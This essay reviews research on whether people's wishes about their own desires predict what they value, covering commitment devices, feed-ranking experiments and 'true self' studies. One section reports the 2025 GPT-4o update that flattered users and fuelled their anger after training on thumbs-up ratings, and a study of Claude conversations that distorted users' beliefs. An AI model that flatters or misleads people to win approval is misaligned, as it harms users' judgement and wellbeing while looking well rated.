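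In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* (2020), Sally Sadoff, Anya Samek and Charles Sprenger ran grocery delivery programmes in which people chose food in advance and could change their choices when it arrived, as many did. When the researchers offered to make the advance choices binding, about half accepted, but those who accepted were less likely to be the ones who changed their minds. Apparently the people who most needed commitment were less aware of needing it. If so, someone may genuinely want to eat better and still see no point in a binding choice.

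Refusing a commitment can also be sensible, even for people with good self-control, because they may not know what they will need next week. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) reports an experiment on sharing personal data in which participants valued flexibility more than committing themselves in advance.

Suchy and Toussaert found more than 50 studies of commitment devices, with take-up ranging from 11% for the CARES accounts to 93%. Some of this variation must come from differences between the devices and the people, but take-up also seems highest when researchers ask people to rank options and lowest when they ask them to put a price on each. Suchy and Toussaert plan to test this by asking the same people about seven versions of a food-ordering site, using each of three methods twice. People can ask for fewer options in one comparison and more in another, so the design doesn't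 steer them towards commitment.

### Wishing for a different personality

Locks and deposits mostly reveal how people plan to behave. The wish to be more outgoing is closer to a second-order desire, because those who have it want to come to enjoy company, not just get through one party. No such device exists for this wish, but researchers can check whether people who have it later change.

*Volitional Personality Trait Change* (2015), by Nathan Hudson and Chris Fraley, reports two sixteen-week experiments. Participants who said at the start that they wanted more of a trait, such as extraversion, tended to report increases in that trait and in everyday behaviour typical of it. Hudson and Fraley also tested two ways of helping people change. Training participants to form specific plans, such as "if someone sits next to me, I'll introduce myself", helped, but the other method had no effect.

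The wishes therefore predicted changes in how participants rated themselves, and did so more strongly when people turned them into plans. But someone who hopes to become outgoing may notice their sociable moments more, so reports from friends who didn't know about the goal would be better evidence. Some participants may also have been changing already, and formed the wish because they liked the change.

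### What a refusal shows

Caplan argues from low take-up when he calls stickK a "rounding error". Giné and colleagues disclose that Karlan was president of stickK, so he had an interest in a different conclusion. But the facts partly support Caplan, since only 5% of Allcott and colleagues' sample already used an app to limit their phone use.

When nearly everyone refuses a deposit contract, a smoker's refusal is almost no evidence that they wouldn't want to quit on reflection. Eight in ten American smokers say they want to quit, according to NBER's summary of *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* Suppose that 80% of a group of smokers would want to quit on reflection, that 11% accept a deposit contract, as in the Philippines, and that everyone who accepts is among the 80%. Then out of 100 smokers, 89 refuse, and 69 of those 89, or 78%, would want to quit, which is barely lower than the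 80% for the whole group.

Refusing a commitment device is stronger evidence against a stated wish to change when the device is free, works well and carries no risk, because there are fewer other explanations for the refusal. Even then, someone who says they want to scroll less may refuse because they overestimate their self-control, know they would just pick up a tablet, or want to put the phone down without being made to.

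No existing study separates these explanations and also asks about second-order desires, but an experiment could. Researchers would ask a random half of a group of feed users at the start whether they wished they enjoyed the feed less, and ask the other half only at the end. Everyone would get repeated chances to choose among three free tools. The first would lock the app after an hour. The second would reward staying longer, to identify people who accept any tool they are offered. The third would leave the app open but make the feed less moreish, in the sense of the earlier two-system model. A student with an exam would have good reason to choose the lock, whereas someone who wants to enjoy the feed less should be more interested in the third tool. After a few months, the researchers would withdraw the tools, show people records of their evenings, give them a quiet week to think, and offer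 the same choice again.

Caplan's view would gain support if people who expressed the wish were no keener on the duller feed than anyone else. If people chose that feed only when they had been asked about the wish beforehand, the question probably created the demand. The wish would look like good evidence of a reflective preference if people who expressed it chose the duller feed whether or not they had been asked beforehand, and chose it again after living with both feeds.

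## Whether people judge themselves better off when systems follow their stated ideals

Developers can change what a feed shows, while an app lock can only block it. They could stop using clicks to choose content and instead show people what they would like to want. Researchers have begun to test whether people would then judge themselves better off.

Few of these studies include questions about second-order desires. "Do you want to see posts like this?" and "Did you enjoy it?" are both first-order questions. The wording of a study's questions therefore heavily affects what the study shows.

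### Articles people would ideally want to read

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment closest to this question, in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They first asked 898 people to rate 52 social media posts about news articles. People answered "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?" for each post on a 100-point scale.

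Khambatta and colleagues describe an ideal preference as one that a person desires to hold, which would make it second-order, but their question can also pick up first-order preferences. Someone might give a long article about pensions 90 points because they wish pensions interested them, or because pensions already interest them and they would read it if they had a free evening. Only the first reason involves a second-order desire.

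The researchers used these ratings to train two sets of models, one to predict what a person actually wants to read and the other to predict what they ideally want to read. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants said how likely they were to read each of 42 articles now or save it for later. The models used these answers to predict which of ten further articles each person would most actually want and which they would most ideally want. About a third of participants, chosen at random, got the first article, others got the second, and the rest got one of the ten at random. Both kinds of personal recommendation beat the random one on every measure.

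The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two methods picked different articles. For example, the "actual" models were more likely to recommend an article about a celebrity paternity scandal, while the "ideal" models were more likely to recommend one with personal finance tips. Participants could accept the recommendation or take a random article instead, but everyone then read the recommended one.

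| Measure | Fitted to actual preferences | Fitted to ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt that reading it made them better off (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay for the service per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

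All these differences are statistically significant. People enjoyed the "ideal" articles less but still felt better off for reading them, so they don't just mean enjoyment when they say they are better off.

These ratings of benefit may, however, mean something close to "this is the sort of thing I ought to read". Somebody who already believes that sensible people read about personal finance will probably still believe it two minutes later. If so, the rating repeats the stated ideal instead of testing it. Asking people to pay would be a better test, but nobody had to, and the difference in whether people would use the service again is small.

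The design also made it fairly easy for the ideal recommendations to do well. Khambatta and colleagues selected the ten articles partly because they produced large gaps between actual and ideal preferences. When the researchers checked their models on the original 898 people, switching from the "actual" recommendation to the "ideal" one lowered people's actual preference for the recommended article from 57 points to 52 but raised their ideal preference from 50 to 65. The results might be quite different for an article that people would be proud to have read but are very reluctant to start.

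It also matters that everyone read the article. Outside an experiment, people benefit from an article only if they open it. Suppose we count the lowest rating, 1, as no benefit. The average benefit of reading is then 2.20 for the "actual" articles and 2.91 for the "ideal" ones. Multiplying by the share of people who chose to read gives

0.52 × 2.20 = 1.14 and 0.40 × 2.91 = 1.16,

so the advantage of following ideals almost disappears. This is rough, since a rating isn't a quantity of benefit and people who skip an article do something else with the time. But it suggests that a feed of worthy articles which most people scroll past may do them little good.

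Choosing an article for each person individually, rather than giving everyone the single article with the highest average rating, raised "ideal" ratings by only 3 points but "actual" ratings by 7. People's ideals may therefore have been more alike than their tastes, and a feed that showed everyone more respectable articles might have done nearly as well as one tailored to each person's ideals.

### Posts that Twitter users said they wanted

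Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, studied what Twitter's existing algorithm showed people. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of posts for each. One set was the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown the user, ranked mainly by how likely the user was to reply, share, linger and so on. The other was the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Users saw the two sets mixed in random order and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them posts like each one, answering yes, no or indifferent.

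This is a first-order question about what should be on the screen. Users didn't say what they wanted to want or whether either set left them better off.

Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked timeline than with the chronological one. Yet users preferred the ranked posts overall by only 0.06 standard deviations, where a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average answer. That preference is weaker than would be expected if time spent were a good guide to what people say they want. Users wanted the algorithm's political posts less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's political posts were much angrier, and the ranked timeline as a whole left users feeling worse about their political opponents.

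Engagement and stated preferences differed modestly, and mostly on political content. Someone who likes the cooking videos in their feed and says so gives us no reason to distrust their clicks on them.

Milli and colleagues then worked out what would happen if Twitter ranked posts by users' answers. They took the roughly twenty posts each user had rated and kept the ten that the user most wanted. These posts were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection, but they were less partisan almost entirely because fewer came from the other side. They contained less hostility towards the user's own side, and about as much towards the other side as the algorithm's selection did.

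This is a real danger in ranking by stated preference, and it can also work against a second-order desire. Suppose the scroller wishes they were more willing to listen to people they disagree with, but still answers no to each post by an opponent. A feed that follows those answers will frustrate the wish as much as one that follows clicks.

The danger could be smaller in practice. The pool had only twenty posts, and the algorithm had picked about half of them, so there may have been few civil posts by opponents to choose from. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted posts in favour of those without hostility towards the other side, hostile content fell sharply and users didn't see more from their own side. Milli and colleagues also mention research on Facebook in which ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group.

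### Feeds that people put together

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), a study of 20 Americans aged 19 to 24, found less sign of narrowing. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight news posts and react to them as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts according to how much they would like to see similar content in their ideal feed. This preference is about a feed, so it is also first-order, although the word "ideal" may prompt people to think about their better selves.

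The researchers kept only people who had engaged with low-quality news after giving it one coin or none, so the study can't measure how common such conflicts are. One participant described liking a post about a conspiracy theory and then getting a flood of similar ones they didn't want.

In the second part, participants arranged posts from a set of 15 into an ideal feed and compared it with one ranked by popularity. They found their own feeds more satisfying, and the top posts in those feeds came from more trustworthy sources. Their feeds also mixed political viewpoints about as much as the popularity-ranked one did. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that following stated preferences needn't produce an echo chamber.

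That is a lot to conclude from this design. Participants built feeds for one of three invented characters, such as an 18-year-old "free thinker" who is open to dialogue, rather than for themselves. The researchers used characters to stop people from presenting themselves flatteringly, which is reasonable, but many of us would choose a more balanced feed for a stranger than for ourselves. The 15 posts also covered both sides by design. And people tend to value what they have chosen, so it isn't surprising that they preferred the feeds they had just made.

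People can also describe the feed they want in words. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, asked 400 people to write a description of a feed they would like. Half then had an interview with a language model, which asked about the purpose of the feed, its topics and the qualities of a good post. The other half wrote a second description with more detailed instructions. The researchers used each description to select posts from the social network Bluesky. Participants rated twenty posts from each of their two feeds, from "strongly dislike" to "strongly like", and said which feed they preferred overall:

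| Second feed based on | Preferred the second feed | Neutral | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| A second written description | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The preference for the interview feed is statistically significant, but the slight preference in the second row isn't. Participants liked 56% of the posts in the interview feed, compared with 50% in their first feed.

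Even a sincere stated preference can evidently be a poor description of what someone wants. One participant asked to learn what was happening in "my community", and only the interview established that this meant northeast Ohio. But the interviews didn't always help. Some people found the resulting feed repetitive, and one who wanted posts about Star Wars got fewer of them because the interview had added so many other requirements.

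The experiment compares two ways of asking people what they want. Because neither feed relied on clicks, it doesn't show whether asking people is better than observing their behavior. It also doesn't include anyone saying whether they would be glad to have used the feed.

People who had been through the interview rated the posts in their first feed lower than people who hadn't, although both groups had written their first descriptions in the same way. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the interview made people think harder about what they wanted and become more exacting. If so, a person's satisfaction with a feed depends partly on how much they have thought about what they want, and someone who is satisfied now might not be after reflection. As with the earlier interviews about values, though, the interviewer may have introduced some of the new requirements by offering examples and suggestions.

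### Interests, values and clicks

Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, compared people's stated interests with their clicks outside an experiment, using six months of records from a mobile news app. Users had ticked the news categories that interested them, a plain first-order statement of preference. For 77% of the 698 users whose statements and clicks Park could compare, the category they clicked most was one they had ticked. Chance alone would have produced 55% to 62%, depending on the calculation.

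The overlap was much lower for the top three categories. Park divides the number of categories that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. Someone who ticks politics, science and sport but mostly clicks on politics, business and crime scores 0.2, because one of the five categories appears in both lists. The median user also scored 0.2.

About two thirds of the clicks came from headline sections of the app, so a big crime story could bring in readers with no particular interest in crime. People may also be curious about things they wouldn't think of ticking. For these reasons, the clicks shouldn't be read as weakness of will. The records don't show how long anyone read an article or whether they were glad they had, so we can't tell from them which list better reflects what users want on reflection.

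Questionnaires about people's values may come nearer to that, since they cover roughly what Watson meant by values. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) with the values expressed in their feeds. They used a standard list of 19 values, including tradition, achievement and caring. For each person they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

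People's own values correlated at 0.30 on average with those in posts from the accounts they followed. But the values that X's algorithm tended to promote within those posts correlated at −0.15 with users' own. That correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though in a second study it was slightly positive for Republicans.

The accounts people followed agreed fairly well with their values. So did their likes and reposts, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies showed almost no correlation (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), probably because people often reply to posts that annoy them. The code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. An algorithm that weights replies this heavily can go against people's values even though most of what they do is consistent with them. Epstein and colleagues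 analysed only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and they say that further experiments need to test whether replies cause the problem.

If they are right, platforms could do better by choosing more carefully which behaviour to use, as well as by asking people questions. Morewedge and colleagues suggest looking at what people search for and how quickly they interact with content. Somebody who searches for "cello lessons" has thought more about what they want than somebody who stops scrolling at a cello video.

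In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reordered people's Twitter feeds by the values they had said were important or had set with on-screen controls. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, people could tell the reordered feed from the original without being told which was which, though less easily when they had adjusted several values at once. The new order was almost unrelated to the old one. The experiments tested only whether people could recognise the reordered feed, not whether they were better off with it.

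### Approval of an AI assistant

People who use AI assistants also give immediate approval, and companies have trained models on it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to a small group of users who had tried the update and seemed to like it.

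A thumbs-up means roughly "That was a good answer". It doesn't tell the company whether the person wants an assistant that agrees with them. Many people who enjoyed hearing that their business plan was brilliant would presumably have said they didn't want such an assistant, just as they would say they didn't want such a friend. The episode doesn't prove this, because nobody asked those users later, but it does show that approval can rise while a model gets worse by the company's own standards.

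The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, which describes how its assistant Claude should behave, allows Claude to let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can simply supply it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve their skills. Claude should give emotional support to someone who turns to it for that, while also showing that it cares about their having other support in their life.

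This gives weight to the kind of person people want to be, even when they haven't said what that is. Claude has to guess what those users would endorse, and Anthropic needs a way to check whether it guessed right.

Anthropic's own data suggest that immediate ratings are a poor way to find out whether people judge themselves better off. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases where Claude might distort a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among the conversations users had rated, those with some potential for distortion got more approval than average.

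Approval fell below average when a conversation contained signs that Claude had actually distorted someone's actions or value judgments, such as when a person sent a message Claude wrote for them and then regretted it. But approval stayed high when people seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs.

The first of these results supports the idea that people's later judgments are better evidence of their reflective preferences, since they had seen how the advice turned out. The second shows that time alone isn't enough, because someone who still believes a falsehood hasn't done the informed thinking that a reflective preference requires. The comparison is also between different conversations, not between one person's earlier and later views, and it includes only people who chose to leave a rating.

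### A longer trial

Khambatta's participants read a single article, and Popowski's spent about forty minutes on the whole study. Users might enjoy a feed built on their ideals for a week and find it a chore by the second month. They might also come to like what they had wished they liked, a benefit that a single session would miss. The closest thing to long-term evidence comes from the platforms. According to Milli and colleagues, experts from seven of them agreed at a workshop that using survey answers in ranking can make users more likely to stay. But staying doesn't show that users judge themselves better off, because people also stay with feeds they wish they could leave.

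A better trial would give each person two feeds for four months each, one that learns from clicks and one that learns from answers to a properly second-order question, such as "Which of your interests do you wish were stronger, and which do you wish were weaker?" Half the participants would start with each feed. The feeds would be unlabeled, because people might feel better just from knowing that a feed followed their ideals. After a month without either, participants would review a sample of what each feed had shown them, along with how long they had spent on it, and choose one feed to keep for the next year.

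That choice would be better evidence than a rating, because people would have to live with it and would know both alternatives. If 55% of people preferred one feed, researchers would need about 1,050 participants to finish the trial for a 90% chance of detecting that preference. They should also collect evidence other than self-reports. Phones can record when people put them down at night, and friends who don't know which feed a participant has can report whether the participant seems more rested or better company.

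A separate group should get a feed based on the average participant's ideals instead of their own. If they were just as happy as the people whose feeds followed their own ideals, the benefit would come from generally better content, and we would have learned little about the value of anyone's own second-order desires.

If most people kept the feed based on their own ideals, and preferred it more often than the other group preferred the average one, their wishes would have been a good guide to what they wanted after trying both. If they praised that feed in surveys but chose to keep the one based on clicks, Caplan's account of these wishes would look much more plausible. The researchers would also have to ask the second-order question again at the end, because if people's ideals had drifted towards whichever feed they used last, their final choice would partly reflect the trial itself.

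A company could run a cheaper version for assistants by showing people one of their own conversations a month later and asking them to rate it again. Anyone who had come away with a false belief would need to hear the facts first, or they would probably give the same rating.

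## Whether second-order desires are a person's own values or social norms

A feed built on people's ideals could leave them better off even if the ideals weren't really theirs. The scroller who says "I wish I enjoyed this less" may think they are wasting their evenings. They may instead be happy with their evenings but want to stop enjoying the feed because their sister despises people who are always on their phones. Or they may have no such wish, and say they do because it seems like the sensible thing to tell a researcher.

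The sister's contempt gives the scroller a reason to change their habits, whereas the researcher's presence only gives them a reason to talk as if they wanted to. Researchers could therefore tell the explanations apart by changing the circumstances one at a time:

| Source of the statement | The answer is anonymous | Nobody in the person's life minds the habit | The question comes on an ordinary day, not just after a news story about phones |
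|---|---|---|---|
| A value | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer |
| Fear of disapproval | Same answer, because the sister still disapproves | The wish fades | Same answer while she disapproves |
| A belief about what one ought to say | People stop saying it | Same answer, if the researcher still seems to expect it | People say it less often |

These are only tendencies, since a news story can also remind people of something they value.

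Commitment devices can't show whether people are acting on their own values or out of fear of disapproval, since someone who dreads a sister's remarks about their scrolling might also set an app lock and keep it.

Where scrolling is considered shameful, even people who would be content with how much they scroll say they wish they scrolled less, so saying it is weak evidence that someone would want less on reflection. It is much stronger evidence among friends who spend much of their time online and laugh at anyone who cuts down. Suppose 40% of the friends who would want less on reflection express the wish, but only 5% of those who would be content do. Hearing a friend express it then multiplies the odds that they would want less by 8.

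### Which desire people call the real one

A common way to separate a person's values from absorbed norms is to ask which side of an inner conflict reflects who the person "really is". Experiments on the "true self" show that the answer depends heavily on who is judging.

In 2014 George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe asked 130 people to imagine strangers who had changed, and to say whether each change came from the stranger's "true self" (the deepest part of them), their "surface self" (things they had learned from society or other people) or neither. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the study with 803 Americans. Each participant read about four changes for the better, four for the worse and four neutral ones. On average, they attributed 2.72 of the good changes, 2.14 of the bad ones and 1.46 of the neutral ones to the true self.

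When someone stopped being an alcoholic, 65% of participants attributed the change to the person's true self, compared with 35% when someone became an alcoholic. In the second case, 60% attributed the change to things learned from society or other people. A boss's change was an exception, because participants were more likely to attribute it to the true self when it was for the worse. But in most cases, calling a change "learned from society" seems to be partly a way of disapproving of it.

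Another of the 2014 studies used changes that divide people politically, such as an atheist becoming religious or someone who denied global warming starting to support the environment. Lee and Feldman's participants rated on a nine-point scale how far each change came from the person's true self:

| Participants | Changes towards liberal values | Changes towards conservative values |
|---|---|---|
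| Liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

The political effect was much larger than in the original study. Participants were also slightly more likely to attribute a change to the true self if they thought it fitted social norms, so conforming to a norm evidently doesn't make a change look superficial. Most of the correlations were weak, though (between 0.07 and 0.30).

### Jim's unwanted urge

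The scroller has two conflicting desires. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) describes a study by Newman, Bloom and Knobe about a man with this kind of conflict. In one version, he feels a strong distaste for gay people but concludes on reflection that homosexuality is perfectly acceptable. In the other, he wants to sleep with men but concludes on reflection that doing so is wrong. Liberals tended to say that his considered belief belonged to his true self in the first version but not in the second, and conservatives tended to say the opposite.

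Newman and colleagues then asked 54 undergraduates about Jim, who has an explicit second-order desire. In one version, Jim lives among people who believe in racial equality and agrees with them, but sometimes feels drawn towards discrimination and wishes he didn't. In the other, he lives among racists and agrees with them, but sometimes feels drawn towards equality and wishes he didn't. His wish fits his culture in both versions. Participants rated four statements from 1 (strongly agree) to 9 (strongly disagree):

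| Statement | Drawn towards equality | Drawn towards discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| His true self draws him to it | 4.07 | 5.63 |
| He actually values it | 4.41 | 6.63 |
| His feelings draw him to it | 3.93 | 4.22 |
| His beliefs draw him to it | 6.33 | 6.59 |

Only the differences in the top two rows are statistically significant. Participants therefore seem to have understood that Jim's feelings and beliefs conflicted in the same way in both versions, but they sided with whichever part of him favoured equality. Lewis defines valuing as desiring to desire, and by that definition Jim doesn't value what his urge draws him towards in either version.

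In an experiment with 327 people, Newman and colleagues asked separately about the true self and about second-order desires. Some participants read about a man who smashes a car window in uncontrollable anger or gives away his jacket in uncontrollable sympathy, and others read about a man who does the same thing deliberately. Participants thought the impulsive men wanted their impulses less than the deliberate men did, whether the act was good or bad. But acting impulsively lowered true-self ratings only when the act was bad (from 7.11 to 6.11 on a nine-point scale, compared with 7.18 and 7.14 for good acts). The true-self ratings statistically helped to explain how much praise or blame participants assigned, while the ratings of second-order desires didn't. However, the pattern of praise and blame was itself only marginally significant.

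Moral views also affect what people call weakness. In another of these experiments, 139 people read about a professional criminal who either decided to quit but carried on, or decided to carry on but quit. They were much more willing to call him weak-willed in the first case. Similarly, someone who hates social media may call a second hour of scrolling a failure of will, but wouldn't say this of a person who planned to spend the evening scrolling and gave in to the temptation to read a novel.

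### Knobe's argument

Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, concludes that philosophers have misunderstood why Frankfurt's examples of addicts are persuasive. He imagines Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Most of us feel that the craving isn't part of the real Sandra, and philosophers usually explain this by saying that she rejects it. But suppose that Sandra is repelled by heroin and wishes she weren't, because all her friends use it and she wants to fit in. She now rejects her aversion, yet we don't feel that it is foreign to her. Knobe infers that we see whichever desire we think is good as the person's own, and that this is usually also the desire the person endorses, because people mostly reject urges that others also consider bad.

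To remove the influence of morality, Knobe describes a student who strongly wants to study one subject but concludes, whenever she thinks about it, that she should study another. He says most people see the unreflective desire as closer to her true self, though he gives no figures. *Deciding to be authentic* reports five preregistered experiments that also link authenticity with intuitive choice.

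However, readers of the story about the student may suspect that her "should" comes from her parents. In an interview with Reed (2026), *Kyungmin Nam on agency, morality, and authenticity*, the psychologist Kyungmin Nam describes experiments that suggest this would matter. Participants read about Daniel, who either becomes a musician against his parents' wishes or gives in to pressure and becomes a doctor. Afterwards his personality changes for the better or the worse. Participants thought that a change for the worse after a free choice reflected his true self more than a change for the better after a forced one. People may therefore discount the student's conclusion because they suspect that someone else imposed it, not because she reached it by reflection.

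*The Head, Heart, and Soul*, a paper reporting four experiments with 3,399 Americans, tests morally neutral and morally bad options more systematically. In the first experiment, people imagined that they or somebody else felt torn about an act, with their gut favouring it and their head opposing it, or the reverse. They then said what revealed the person's true preference. The *Supplemental Online Materials (SOM) for The Head, Heart, and Soul* give these estimates:

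| Conflict | The gut reveals it | The head reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Over a neutral act, such as buying a coffee | 54.5% | 42.5% |
| Gut favours a bad act, such as stealing a sandwich | 14.6% | 51.2% |
| Head favours a bad act | 45.9% | 14.7% |

The preference for the gut in neutral cases wasn't statistically significant here, so the evidence for it is weaker than Knobe's example suggests. The reversal between the other two rows is much clearer. People also seem not to notice this reversal in themselves. In a separate study, fewer than one in ten said that a true preference is whatever most people would agree is good or right.

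### What the experiments show about observers

A person's sense of which wishes are authentic is a poor guide to somebody else's preferences. *What I Really Really Want* (2025) argues that some of our existing preferences have a special status, and that people who design nudges should try to discover them. Designers who rely on intuition to do this may mistake their own values for other people's true preferences.

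But the experiments don't measure what anybody would want on reflection. Jim and Sandra are invented, and participants judged only who they were deep down. A participant could think that Sandra's aversion to heroin reflects who she really is and still expect her to keep wishing she didn't have it.

Participants could also be right about what a person would want on reflection. If Jim wants to discriminate only because he has false beliefs about other races, he would probably lose that wish once he knew the facts, and the participants who sided with his urge towards equality would be right. To know this, though, we would have to find out what his wish depends on, because our disapproval of racism, however justified, isn't evidence about Jim's psychology.

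Garrison, Rivera and colleagues (2023) found in *Authentic for Thee But Not for Me* that people saw impulsive acts as more authentic in others but self-control as more authentic in themselves, though this result only partly replicated. When the researchers adjusted for how positive the behaviour was, impulsive acts seemed more authentic overall, especially in other people. By contrast, Neuroscience News' *In Gut We Trust When It Comes to Choices* describes experiments in which people saw more of their true selves in their own choices when they had relied on feelings.

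Morality may matter even more when people judge themselves. In the first experiment of *The Head, Heart, and Soul*, participants were particularly reluctant to say they themselves truly preferred a bad act. For the same reason, if the scroller has absorbed the idea that scrolling is shameful, they could sincerely say the second hour "isn't really me" without having examined what they get from it.

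### How much of a wish is for show

Strohminger, in *'True self' Journal Club*, thinks it unlikely that people claim to have a good true self just to look good, because they believe others have one too. But someone who reports a wish about their own habits does have a reputation to protect.

Researchers can compare anonymous answers with named ones, but not everyone believes a promise of anonymity. Indirect questioning avoids this problem. Half the participants see four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same list with "I wish I enjoyed my feed less" added. If the first group reports 1.9 true statements on average and the second 2.4, about half of the people have the wish, although no individual has admitted to it. If 70% claim to have it when asked by name, the extra 20 or so percentage points come from people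 trying to look good.

The method needs large samples. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of about one statement, the estimate could easily be off by nine percentage points. Researchers also can't use it to learn about a particular scroller, and they would count the one with the contemptuous sister as having the wish, because that person does have it.

Similar ideals are a weaker sign of social pressure. In the experiment on recommended articles, people's ideals seemed more alike than their tastes, as we would expect if they had absorbed the same norms. But almost everyone has some use for personal finance tips, so people could have reached similar ideals independently.

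### Whether second-order desires last longer

Ashton and Franklin's claim that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences could help distinguish a person's own values from social norms, since an answer that changes with every audience is unlikely to reflect the person's own values. ISSEP's *The Role of the True Self in the Search for Meaning* describes research in which people thought that a trait of their true self would last for decades, and that they would have had it even in a different historical period. But people could be wrong about how stable these traits are.

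Measuring stability requires some care, because some questions produce noisier answers than others. Suppose that people's answers about how long they want to scroll correlate at 0.5 over six months, and their answers about whether they want to enjoy it at 0.6. The second-order desire looks more stable. But suppose also that, when researchers ask each question twice in the same week, the correlations are 0.6 and 0.9. We can correct for the noise by dividing the six-month correlation by the one-week correlation, which gives

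0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83 and 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67.

On these invented numbers, the first-order preference is actually more stable, and people just answer the question about it less consistently.

Even a stable wish could depend on other people's approval. Someone who lives for forty years in a town where everyone disapproves of idleness may wish to be less idle the whole time. If the wish persists after they leave, that is stronger evidence that it is their own.

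### When a norm becomes a person's own

A wish can come from society and still be a person's own, since nearly all our values came from somebody else at first. A child brushes her teeth because her parents insist. At thirty, living alone, she is no longer just obeying her parents but brushes because she wants to keep her teeth.

The Dish's *The True Self* (2011) quotes Noah Millman making a similar point about Mark Pierpont, a follower of the "ex-gay" movement whom Knobe had used as an example. Millman thinks Pierpont would see his real self as the one in conflict. His desires and their repression "both come from him," rather than from the devil and society respectively. This is a good objection to dismissing a wish merely because a church or a family taught it. But Pierpont's wish can be his own and still be something he would give up on reflection.

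One test of whether a norm has become someone's own is whether the desire survives when nobody will punish them for lacking it. If the man from a strict family who wants not to enjoy dancing moves to a city where everybody dances, and the want disappears within a week, he was probably afraid of his family. But a desire that depends on social consequences can still be a person's own. A father who wants to scroll less because his daughter minds may lose the wish when she leaves home, even though he cared about her company all along.

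Guilt can also persist after the threat of a penalty is gone. After twenty years in the city, the man might still feel uneasy about dancing, although he thinks the rule is absurd and wishes he could forget it. His want has lasted long after the penalty was removed, yet it seems less his own than the father's short-lived wish.

Learning where a desire came from is a better test for this man. Suppose he finds out that his family banned dancing because his grandfather had quarrelled with the owner of the dance hall. That gives him a reason to drop the rule if he had thought it protected people from harm, but it needn't change his mind if he values restraint for other reasons. However, being told "You only think that because of your parents" may embarrass him into giving up something he values, since people also reject ideas just because somebody imposed them.

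How long a desire lasts is the weakest of the three criteria. A lasting desire is less likely to be a passing mood, but people can outgrow values that were fully their own.

### A test with new neighbours

Some universities assign first-year students to shared flats at random, so researchers could study the effect of flatmates' disapproval without arranging it themselves. Before the students arrived, the researchers would ask them, both directly and with the list method, whether they wished they enjoyed their feeds less. They would repeat the questions after a month and after a year, and record whether flatmates disapproved of scrolling. At the end, they would tell a random half of the students, in neutral terms, where common beliefs about feeds come from and how good the evidence for them is.

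If far more students expressed the wish directly than the lists implied, many of them would be saying what they thought they should. If the wish faded within a month in the tolerant flats but not in the disapproving ones, fear of disapproval would be the likely cause. A slow decline over the year would instead suggest that students had absorbed one norm at home and were now absorbing a different one. A student who still had the wish after a year in a tolerant flat, and kept it after learning where it came from, would meet all three criteria for the wish being their own.

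The researchers would also have to ask students why they had changed their minds. A student might drop the wish because scrolling has become a social activity, with flatmates talking about what they find, when at home it was solitary. In the data, that student would look the same as one who had held the wish only out of fear of their parents.
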